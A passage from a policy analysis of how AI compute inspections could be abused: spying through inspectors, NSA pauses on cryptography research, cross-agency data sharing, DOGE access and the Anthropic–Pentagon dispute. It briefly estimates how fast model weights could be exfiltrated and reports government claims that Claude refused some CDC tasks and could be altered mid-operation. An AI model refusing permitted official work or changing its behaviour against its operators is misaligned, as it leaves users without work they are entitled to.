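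The public evidence is far weaker than in the UNSCOM case. No American or Israeli official has confirmed a transfer of inspection findings, and nobody outside Iran seems to have authenticated the documents. Contacts between Grossi and Israeli officials would prove little, because Israel is a member of the IAEA. Israel also had other ways to learn scientists' names, including the nuclear archive its agents stole from Tehran in 2018. In May 2025, the IAEA had itself complained that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents.

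Iran still used the accusation to justify restricting inspections. An inspecting body that can't show where its findings went will struggle to refute such a charge, even if it has done nothing wrong.

### Inspectors from a rival state

If the United States and China agreed to limit training compute and to inspect each other's data centres, each government would have to assume that some of the other's inspectors worked for an intelligence service.

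Inspectors could map the sites. Satellites already show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, so a visit would mainly reveal which hall holds the training cluster, where a fault would stop it, and how the guards work. A saboteur could use this information, as could a military planner if the two countries went to war. Ritter's story about the barracks is unproven, but it describes the same danger.

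Intelligence agencies could also use inspections to plant devices, and UNSCOM's camera relay suggests that these could be hidden in monitoring equipment. A power meter or network monitor that checks a compute claim may have to stay in place for months, and inspectors won't trust its readings if the developer is free to open it. Both conditions would also make it easier to hide a microphone or a receiver. Radio interception would probably collect less than it did in Iraq, because traffic inside a data centre mostly runs through cables and much of it may be encrypted. A hidden device might collect more by recording conversations or passwords.

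Copying the weights would require more access. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector could copy them in about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. A hidden transmitter that sent one megabit per second would need about six months.

Barring inspectors from ever connecting anything to the machines that hold the weights would prevent the quickest kind of theft. A transmitter could still send out a stolen password in an instant, and that password might let hackers in from abroad. Managed access and the use of equipment that both sides have examined could reduce these risks further.

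The comparison with Iraq has limits. Iraq accepted inspections after losing a war, and it had no inspectors of its own in the United States. Two rivals that inspected each other could both retaliate if they caught a spy, which might discourage crude attempts. But if one country's developers were six months ahead, the other country would learn more from each visit, even if both followed identical rules.

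The inspected government can also spy on the inspectors. Jacobs describes an extensive Iraqi counter-intelligence network that collected information about UNSCOM's activities so that Iraq could hide evidence. An inspector's laptop could reveal which sites the other government suspects and how it found them.

An international body that employed its own inspectors would reduce the risk, as the UN panel hoped, but it would have trouble finding them. Many of the people who understand the largest training clusters work for the companies that own them, or did until recently. If the body couldn't recruit enough of these people, it might have to borrow experts from governments, as UNSCOM did.

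### A developer's own security agencies

The NSA already has a formal role in the voluntary testing scheme, so a developer's own government doesn't need to hide spies among the inspectors. The agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, and it could use a weakness that a developer reports for either purpose. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*).

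The two roles became a practical problem in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the government. In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked them to pause their cryptography research.

Anonymous sources in a Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google had also paused its work, bringing it almost to a standstill in November. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reports that the government asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

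OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is an argument against a pause, but the companies neither confirmed nor denied that one was under way.

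According to Geo News, the NSA is also considering requiring government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limiting what commercial users can do, and getting a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters couldn't establish whether these rules would be binding or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption because its interest there is so strong.

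The companies reported what their models could do, and the government responded by asking them to stop a line of research. A developer deciding how much to tell an inspector about its training runs could reasonably worry about a similar request. These events were not compute inspections, however, and there is no public evidence that the NSA stole trade secrets or exploited the weaknesses.

One of the sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those figures are right and Chinese developers kept working on cryptography at full speed, the pause could have erased about two-thirds of the American lead in that field. Under a clearance rule, some of the companies' foreign researchers could also lose access to their own work.

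Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the findings, and that the centre's chief technical officer then publicly confirmed the discovery was new and valid. The companies may have agreed to this, and warning an ally about a flaw in shared technology is sensible. But the same channel could carry chip counts or cluster locations, which a developer might not expect another country's security agency to see.

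VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the government's approach overall. If he is right, a developer that thought the NSA had treated it unfairly would struggle to prove this, because it couldn't see how the agency had treated its competitors.

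### The case for involving security agencies

The main argument for the NSA's role is that few others could do the work. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, and some of their tools have long been highly classified. The companies also told CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (called CAISI until 2026), about their progress on code-breaking, but CAISSI is a civilian body without a code-breaking arm.

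The NSA also seems to have acted as a defender in this case. On 2 December it called for an immediate move to newer encryption that doesn't share the weaknesses, and VandeHei says the call came sooner than even the companies expected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how conflicting warnings that week confused even cybersecurity experts, until the companies and the government issued coordinated statements. Such coordination would have been difficult if the companies had kept their findings from the security agencies.

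Intelligence agencies also have the advantage of cleared staff and separate networks for secrets, whereas the OCC's examiners relied on ordinary email. These protections don't guarantee safety. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the NSA, and criminals and foreign governments used some of them in attacks around the world.

Intelligence agencies can also find things that declarations leave out. An inspecting body that checks the records of every data centre on its list can still miss one that isn't on it. Satellite photographs or intercepted messages might reveal the unlisted site, as they helped reveal Iraq's hidden equipment. The agencies can also warn developers about foreign spies, which matters because they fear that China could steal the cryptography research.

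How much control a developer keeps depends on the terms of access. In June, Defense One (2026) reported that NSA testers had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos model because their authority to use it came through a programme that Anthropic had set up. A developer couldn't withdraw access so easily if the law required it to provide that access. The NSA's internal checks are a poor substitute for the developer's control. An agency official told Defense One (2026) in August that people would always check the agency's use of AI for compliance with the law, but surveillance law was not written to protect a company's training methods.

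UNMOVIC's one-way rule would work better for compute inspections than for tests of a model's capabilities. Finding out whether a model can break codes may require NSA specialists to work with it directly, and they would inevitably learn the results. Checking how many operations were used to train it requires chip records, some arithmetic and people who understand data centres. A civilian inspecting body could do that with its own staff, accept tips from the NSA about undeclared sites, and keep the developer's records to itself.

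## Findings passed to trade and industrial-policy agencies

Even if intelligence agencies never saw compute findings, officials elsewhere in government would have reasons to want them. Some agencies subsidise, tax, buy from or own shares in chip and AI companies, and all of these jobs are easier if the agency knows how much computing power each company has and what it costs. In the known cases, governments collected a lot of commercially valuable information, but there is much less evidence that officials passed it to a competitor.

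### What the figures would tell a trade official

Chip counts and power records from several developers would show which are short of chips and which have chips idle for lack of electricity. That would help officials decide on export licences, subsidies or grid connections. It would also help officials who want to drive a hard bargain, since a company that badly needs power will accept worse terms to get it.

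Repeated inspections would also reveal trends. If a developer did 10% of its training on a new supplier's chips one year and 40% the next, inspectors would see that the supplier was gaining business, perhaps months before its accounts showed it. A government that owned shares in the supplier, or in a rival, would have a financial interest in knowing this.

A developer's costs are hard to see from outside, but an inspector who estimates training compute from hardware needs to know what share of the chips' top speed the developer reached. A developer that reaches 45% needs a third fewer chip-hours for the same training run than one that reaches 30% on the same chips. A government department that buys AI services could use a developer's figure to push for a lower price.

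### The Commerce Department's combined roles

The US Commerce Department does several of these jobs. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, including those on advanced chips. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISI, the AI testing centre, and the office that awards subsidies to chip factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022. In August 2025, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with subsidies it had already promised the company.

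CAISSI has both a safety and a commercial mission. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it tests models for security risks under voluntary agreements, assesses international competition in AI, and guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It coordinates its evaluations with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, among others.

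The centre has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, who is also responsible for export controls and chip subsidies. A bill that the House Science Committee (2026) published in June would have the centre help outside organisations and federal agencies exchange information to reduce security risks, including economic ones.

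When one department houses both AI oversight and trade policy, officials have an opportunity to pass findings along, but this doesn't prove that anyone has done so. CAISI mainly studies what models can do, not how much compute went into them. Like the US government, the European Commission both oversees and promotes AI, since it supervises developers under the AI Act and funds computing centres for Europe's own AI industry.

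### The 2021 request to chipmakers

The Commerce Department has already tried to collect sensitive data from an entire industry. During the global chip shortage, its Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) asked companies to report their sales, stocks, order backlogs, delivery times and plans for new capacity by 8 November 2021. It also asked for each product's top three customers and the share of sales that went to each. Companies could mark their answers confidential if they also supplied a public version.

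The Biden administration's request for supply chain data was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel answers. SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021) describes the reaction in Asia. South Korea's trade ministry expressed concern about the request's scope. In Taiwan, an investor asked a court to stop TSMC, the country's largest chipmaker, from giving customers' names to foreign governments. An opposition politician asked whether the company could stay competitive if it supplied everything Washington wanted. TSMC's general counsel said it would never hand over sensitive client data.

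The companies eventually answered but left out the most sensitive information. Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data* reports that TSMC included nothing about specific customers. Samsung also withheld customer information, citing its contracts, after consulting the department. An analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* saw little threat in TSMC's submission because the forecast it contained was already public.

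The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses to its request for information on the semiconductor supply chain. Under its rules, it posted the non-confidential versions in a public online file, but its summary of the results gave only combined figures. For example, the department's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that the typical buyer's stock of hard-to-get chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. Officials also promised to look into claims of unusually high prices. The department's press release *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need* used the results to press Congress for $52 billion in chip funding.

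US officials collected data from chipmakers to relieve a chip shortage and then used it to argue for subsidies. This second use was mild and public, and there is no public evidence that any company's answers reached a competitor. But the chipmakers had unusual bargaining power, because the request was formally voluntary and the United States could not easily replace TSMC or Samsung as suppliers. A small AI developer that received a binding demand for its job logs would find it harder to negotiate.

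### What subsidy applicants had to disclose

The US Commerce Department asked for more detailed figures in its March 2023 guidance for companies seeking CHIPS Act subsidies. It requested yields, the share of each silicon wafer that becomes working chips, which manufacturers usually keep secret. According to *CHIPS Act money may not be worth the trouble*, applicants also had to give their production capacity, operating rates and first-year prices in spreadsheets that let officials check the calculations. Asia Business Daily's *Even the Profit Calculation Excel File is Different* also lists the costs of materials, chemicals and labour among the required figures.

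Anyone with these figures could work out roughly what a chip costs to make. A customer could use that to negotiate a lower price, and a competitor could see where it was behind. South Korean chipmakers said the demands could make the subsidies much less attractive (Jeong and Hwang, 2023, *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act*). But the department had a good reason to ask, because it needed the forecasts to decide how much public money each factory required and to reclaim some of it if profits were higher than expected.

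A month earlier, the American industry's trade association had urged the department to protect confidential information throughout the application process (SIA 2023). NIST's *Handling of Confidential Information* describes the protections. The CHIPS Act exempts the data from public records requests, only people who need the files can see them, and contractors sign confidentiality agreements. But by applying, companies also consent to a policy under which the subsidy office may share their data with other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The office promises to share only what each agency needs for the subsidy programme.

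No public evidence shows that these files leaked or that officials gave them to a competitor. The disclosures did not deter Samsung and SK Hynix, which both signed subsidy agreements in December 2024.

Samsung and Intel both make chips to order for other companies. When Samsung gave the department its figures, the government owned no part of Intel, but eight months after Samsung signed, the government was one of Intel's largest shareholders. The rules still limit use of the files to the subsidy programme and whatever else the law requires. But much of the money for the stake came from that programme, so it isn't clear that the rules would keep the files from the officials who manage the stake. A developer that hands over its chip records faces the same difficulty, because it can judge only the interests the government has at the time, and those may change.

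### Access by Elon Musk's team to competitors' files

A more direct conflict of interest arose in 2025. On 20 January, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, and ordered agencies to give it access to all their unclassified records and computer systems. Elon Musk led DOGE for about four months while keeping his roles at Tesla, SpaceX and his other companies.

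*DOGE Has the Keys to Sensitive Data That Could Help Elon Musk*, a June 2025 Washington Post investigation by Butler, O'Connell and colleagues, found that DOGE had gained the power to view Musk's competitors' trade secrets, unpublished contract details or other sensitive records at at least seven departments and agencies. At least 20 of DOGE's staff had worked for Musk's companies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates financial companies, held business strategies, algorithms and AI models from the makers of payment apps. Many of these companies had resisted handing them over, and the bureau had assured them that it would protect the data. In January 2025, Musk's social network X announced its own payment service. Within weeks, two DOGE staff members had credentials that let them read the bureau's most sensitive records. At NASA, employees filled in a spreadsheet for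 DOGE explaining why the agency should keep, shrink or cancel each of about 13,000 contracts and grants, some of them with SpaceX's competitors.

Butler and colleagues found no evidence that DOGE had viewed or misused government information to benefit Musk's businesses. The administration said staff had agreed to follow the rules on confidentiality and ethics. Courthouse News reported that unions sued in February 2025 to keep DOGE out of Labor Department files, which the unions said included trade secrets of Musk's competitors. CNN reported that a judge refused their emergency request two days later, so DOGE could continue while the case went on.

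The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, has since tried to establish what DOGE saw by examining its teams at six agencies. GAO's *DOGE Data Protection* (2026) reports that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of the agencies. GAO couldn't determine how much access they had because the agencies hadn't provided enough information. The other two agencies didn't say which systems DOGE could use. FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that the top lawyer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, denied that GAO had the authority to conduct the audit.

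The auditors found mixed results where they had access. At a Treasury payments bureau, they found that DOGE had broad access and that one team member had failed to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, they found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the personnel systems they had asked to use. In another report in August 2026, the GAO identified 206 people who had worked for DOGE at the White House and its offices. It obtained training or disclosure records for only 64 of them, according to FedScoop, and 38 had filed financial disclosures.

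DOGE's access is therefore well established, but the claim that Musk's companies benefited remains an allegation. Missing records make that claim hard to prove or refute. The case matters for compute inspections because a civilian inspecting body's files would normally be unclassified, so an order like Trump's would cover them. Musk also owned an AI developer, xAI. If the CFPB had held compute records in 2025, people who had worked for Musk could have gained access to the training plans of xAI's competitors.

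### Chinese reviews and licences

American officials have long complained that Chinese regulators help local companies obtain foreign technology. In 2018, the US Trade Representative's office relayed press reports that Chinese authorities filled regulatory panels with experts who might pass secrets to local competitors, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. A company seeking approval for a product would have to explain it to the panel, which would expose the company's secrets to a rival if the experts worked for or advised one.

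The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Egregious Cases of Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2020) cites a Wall Street Journal account of the chemical company DuPont, which suspected a former Chinese partner of infringing its intellectual property and took the dispute to arbitration. Antitrust investigators then raided DuPont's Shanghai office, and officials reportedly told the company to drop its case if it wanted the investigation resolved. The regulators were applying pressure, as China arguably did in its later investigations of Micron and Nvidia, but the account doesn't show that they gave DuPont's files to the partner.

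Evidence of direct transfers of inspection findings is hard to find. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tools to Address U.S.-China Economic Challenges* (2019) states that Chinese officials can use their discretion in regulatory processes to force foreign companies to transfer technology to Chinese competitors. It adds that officials' demands to use local suppliers are often informal and therefore hard to document. Companies that still want to sell in China have little reason to complain publicly. China's commerce ministry dismissed the main American investigation as "not objective".

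The National Law Review reports that China promised in a January 2020 trade agreement to stop pressuring foreign companies to transfer technology in return for administrative approvals. The promise suggests that complaints about this pressure had some basis, but it does not prove any individual case.

A similar dispute began in 2025 over rare earths, metals used in magnets and many electronic products. Companies that needed Chinese export licences said the commerce ministry asked them for production details and confidential client lists, according to The Tribune's *China demands sensitive business data for rare earth exports, raising global concern*, which summarises a Financial Times report. The ministry may need some of this information to keep the metals out of foreign weapons. It could also use it to work out which factories would stop first if it withheld supplies. The ministry said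 in December that it had consistently approved compliant civilian applications in good time (Wang (2025), in *Ministry*), but that statement doesn't cover what happens to the data.

These cases are most relevant to countries where officials rely on outside experts and want local companies to catch up. If an inspecting body asked engineers from a national AI champion to interpret a foreign developer's job logs, it would create the same problem as the regulatory panels, even if its own staff kept every secret.

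### The case for sharing findings

A government that collects no information also has problems. Bloomberg's *German Firms Hand Over Secrets That China Could Use for Leverage* (2025) reports that German companies gave the Chinese government details of their supply chains, while the German government lacked the same information and had no immediate plan to get it. The German government would have struggled to judge which industries a Chinese embargo would hurt most.

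Export controls on AI chips now depend on detailed data about who has compute. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions on which the United States began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026. The seller must certify that the sales won't materially delay American orders and that total shipments to China won't exceed 50% of comparable shipments to American users. If American users received two million such chips, China could receive at most one million, and a 10% error in the American count would move that limit by 100,000 chips. Records from compute inspections could help officials check the seller's figures.

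Licence holders must also disclose who will use the chips remotely, because a Chinese developer can rent American chips through a cloud company without importing any. Tang and Tran's working group warned that a customer might split a large job across about ten clusters to stay below a reporting threshold. Officials might then have to cut the threshold to a tenth, which would subject more ordinary users to reporting, and cloud companies might have to compare activity across accounts. An inspecting body that already knew which developers were running large jobs could reduce the need for this broad monitoring.

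Energy planners have to forecast demand years ahead because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Developers sometimes request power from several utilities for what will be only one data centre, so counting every request would exaggerate future demand. Inspection records of how much power existing sites draw would give planners a better starting point.

If these agencies can't share findings, each may send its own questionnaire, and the developer will have to trust several offices with copies of the same records. One lawful collection, with published rules on who gets what, could be cheaper and safer, and it would be easier to challenge than an informal request between colleagues. Tang and Tran call for clear limits on what data companies collect for monitoring, how long they keep it, who sees it and why. The same questions apply to data that agencies share.

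Inspectors could also share their findings without sharing the sensitive files. Export officials need chip counts and locations, and energy planners need the power drawn at each site, but neither group needs job logs, code or training settings.

Publishing combined figures, as the Commerce Department did in 2022, would give every company the same information, so none would gain a private advantage. A median from many respondents also hides each company's answer. Combined figures hide less in AI, because so few companies train the largest models. If an agency published the total compute of three developers and two had already announced their own figures, anyone could find the third by subtraction.

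## Inspections used to punish or favour particular firms

Officials can use their discretion over inspections to punish a critic or protect a friend. They decide which developer to inspect, how many records to demand, how long to keep the case open, how to read an unclear compute figure and what to publish. Each choice can also have a good reason. For example, a developer with a huge cluster or a history of late filings deserves more attention than others.

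### The same mistake, treated differently

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. Both forget to count a late stage of training and declare 0.85 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 23% too low. An official could say that this falls within the 30% error that EU rules allow in an estimate, or that leaving out a whole stage isn't an estimating error.

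Alder's chief executive gets on well with the minister. An official phones the company, asks for two documents and accepts a corrected figure three weeks later. Birch's chief executive has criticised the government. The official demands two years of job logs, announces an investigation into a suspected unreported model and takes nine months to finish it. Birch then files the same correction as Alder, but by then it has lost a large customer and given the government detailed records of its research.

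Birch would struggle to prove that the official treated it unfairly, because the rules that protect Alder's secrets also prevent Birch from seeing Alder's file. A reviewer with access to both files would want the notes on why the official picked each company, the two demands for documents, the dates of each step, and the written reasons for calling one gap an estimate and the other an omission. A log of contacts with the minister's office might show the motive.

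Favouritism is even harder to detect than punishment. Alder has no reason to complain, and its competitors don't know that it made a mistake.

Statistics won't help much in detecting whether inspectors target the government's critics, because there are so few large developers. Suppose an inspecting body supervises twelve developers, four of which have criticised the government, and picks three at random each year. All three would be critics only about 2% of the time, so that result would look suspicious. But at least two would be critics about 24% of the time, which is far too often for that result to prove bias.

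### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The best-documented recent clash between the US government and an AI developer was over military procurement and did not involve an inspection. It is still relevant because the court records show how officials reached their decision, and two courts disagreed about whether that decision was lawful.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the relationship as good at first. Anthropic got a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could pick and attack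 a target.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on autonomous attacks and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous attacks and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed. The department objected to giving any company a veto over lawful military operations.

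Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions, which would treat the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

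Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

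The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, approved a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination a day later. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

Hegseth had acted under two laws. One, Section 3252, covers the military's national security systems. The other, Section 4713, comes from a 2018 law on federal technology purchases, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review decisions made under it. Anthropic therefore sued in both California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March.

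### The government's case

Michael's memo argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He described the model as a black box in the hands of a hostile party. He also wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic was using them for public relations and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

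The government could cite one real case from 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but the episode showed that restrictions built into a model could interfere with official work.

The government's lawyers said the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term silently. They noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the department acted only when the company refused the term. This argument is reasonable, because a government that wanted to punish Anthropic for its opinions could have started much sooner.

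Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the designation on practical grounds. He argues that a supplier may criticise the government and refuse its business, but that the military faces uncertainty when a company it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. He says a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work as instructed.

### The August ruling in California

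On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The most important was a retaliation claim, which alleges that the government acted against the plaintiff because of its protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway.

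Lin found evidence of motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed the company's hostility in the press as a reason the risk had grown. The record contained no discussion of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The punishment came one day after Amodei's statement. Lin also thought it made little sense to announce the designation on social media before doing the required analysis, unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

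She found the security case equally unconvincing. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The government offered no rebuttal. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but conceded that this was true of any company's AI model. That left distrust of Anthropic as the only reason for singling it out.

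The government's other actions didn't fit its stated fears. Michael was still trying to close a deal after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, and by April officials were discussing how agencies could use its new Mythos model for sensitive cybersecurity work.

Lin also found that the designation broke the law that was supposed to authorise it. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. The law requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and contained no such explanation. The government admitted that it had no legal basis for the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

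Finally, Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the punishment took effect, since the government had shown no emergency. A short exchange could have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to installed models. Lin said the department remained free to choose a supplier other than Claude's maker.

### The September ruling in Washington

A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion of Claude under Section 4713.

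That law is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt its use. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. He concluded that the department had "ample support" for doubting that Claude would perform as needed.

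The two courts saw the same incidents differently. Lin thought the trouble at the public health agency was a minor problem with a commercial product, and she noted that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the overseas operation. The majority in Washington thought both incidents gave a military customer good reason to worry. Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered that this describes every company's models.

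On free speech, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported more regulation of AI. That doesn't fully answer Lin's reasoning, which rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. On fair procedure, the majority was satisfied that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and then let it contest the decision. Section 4713 allows officials to delay notice for urgent national security reasons.

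The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. They weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented in September. She had been sharply critical of Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

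The rulings can coexist because they concern different decisions. Before the Washington court ruled, the government called the two designations "distinct agency actions" in a filing quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The Washington court did not rule on Trump's order to all agencies or on Hegseth's ban on contractors, but its decision still leaves Anthropic shut out of the department's supply chain.

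Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

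### How far the dispute applies to inspectors

Governments have wide freedom to choose their suppliers and, like other customers, can refuse to buy from a company they don't trust. An inspecting body has to apply the same rules even to companies it dislikes, so a judge might be less willing to accept "we don't trust this developer" from an inspecting body as a reason for harsh treatment. Nothing in the dispute shows that inspectors have retaliated against anyone.

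Anthropic's case shows how much harm an official accusation can do before a court rules. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures after 27 days, which is fast for a court, but her final ruling took six months. News that inspectors suspected a developer of hiding a training run could frighten customers just as quickly.

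Anthropic also had unusually good evidence. The President and the Secretary of War had publicly announced their reasons, and the government had to give the court its internal memo. Even with this evidence, judges in two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. By contrast, an inspector who wanted to punish Birch would only have to ask for more job logs and say that the figures looked odd.

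The California record also shows that two regulators meant to be independent followed Trump's order within days. A court later found that the order was retaliation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, turned down a request to use Claude the day after the order and called such use "strictly prohibited". The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the stock market, told staff to take Claude off its website. Anthropic conceded that there was no evidence that the Federal Reserve's board took part. The two regulators were choosing their own office software, not deciding whom to investigate.

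### How independent the US testing centre is

If the United States started inspecting compute, CAISI would be an obvious candidate to do it. Lin's order records that several offices of its parent, the Commerce Department, also removed Anthropic's products in early March. There is no sign that CAISI changed how it tested Anthropic's models as a result.

Political appointees have reshaped the centre before. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. That June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and gave it a more commercial mission. He was entitled to do this, and new governments often change an agency's priorities.

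The centre has also had little money. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set it up, a twentieth of the maximum value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. The centre depends on developers for access and on politicians for its annual budget, so it has reasons to please both. Under pressure, it might withhold a critical report or run extra tests on a company that has annoyed the White House. Informal reporting to the White House, such as by phone, would make this hard to trace because it would leave no written record for a court to review.

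As long as the framework for the voluntary testing scheme is unpublished, a developer can't easily show that officials asked it for more than the rules allow. Secrecy may be justified for the tests, but it is harder to justify for the rules on who gets tested, how long a test may take and how a developer can object. A lawsuit over the framework could make some of its terms public.

Closer ties to the White House could also benefit the centre by bringing it prominence and money, which would help it hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. If nobody in power listens to the centre, it might keep its independence but lose its work to the NSA, which is far more secretive. So somewhat closer ties may be worthwhile if the White House can set the centre's budget and general priorities but has no say in which developer it examines or what it concludes.

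### China's actions against Micron and Nvidia

China's reviews of two American chipmakers are closer to inspections than the Anthropic dispute is, because regulators examined the companies' products or conduct and announced findings. Both reviews coincided with trade disputes.

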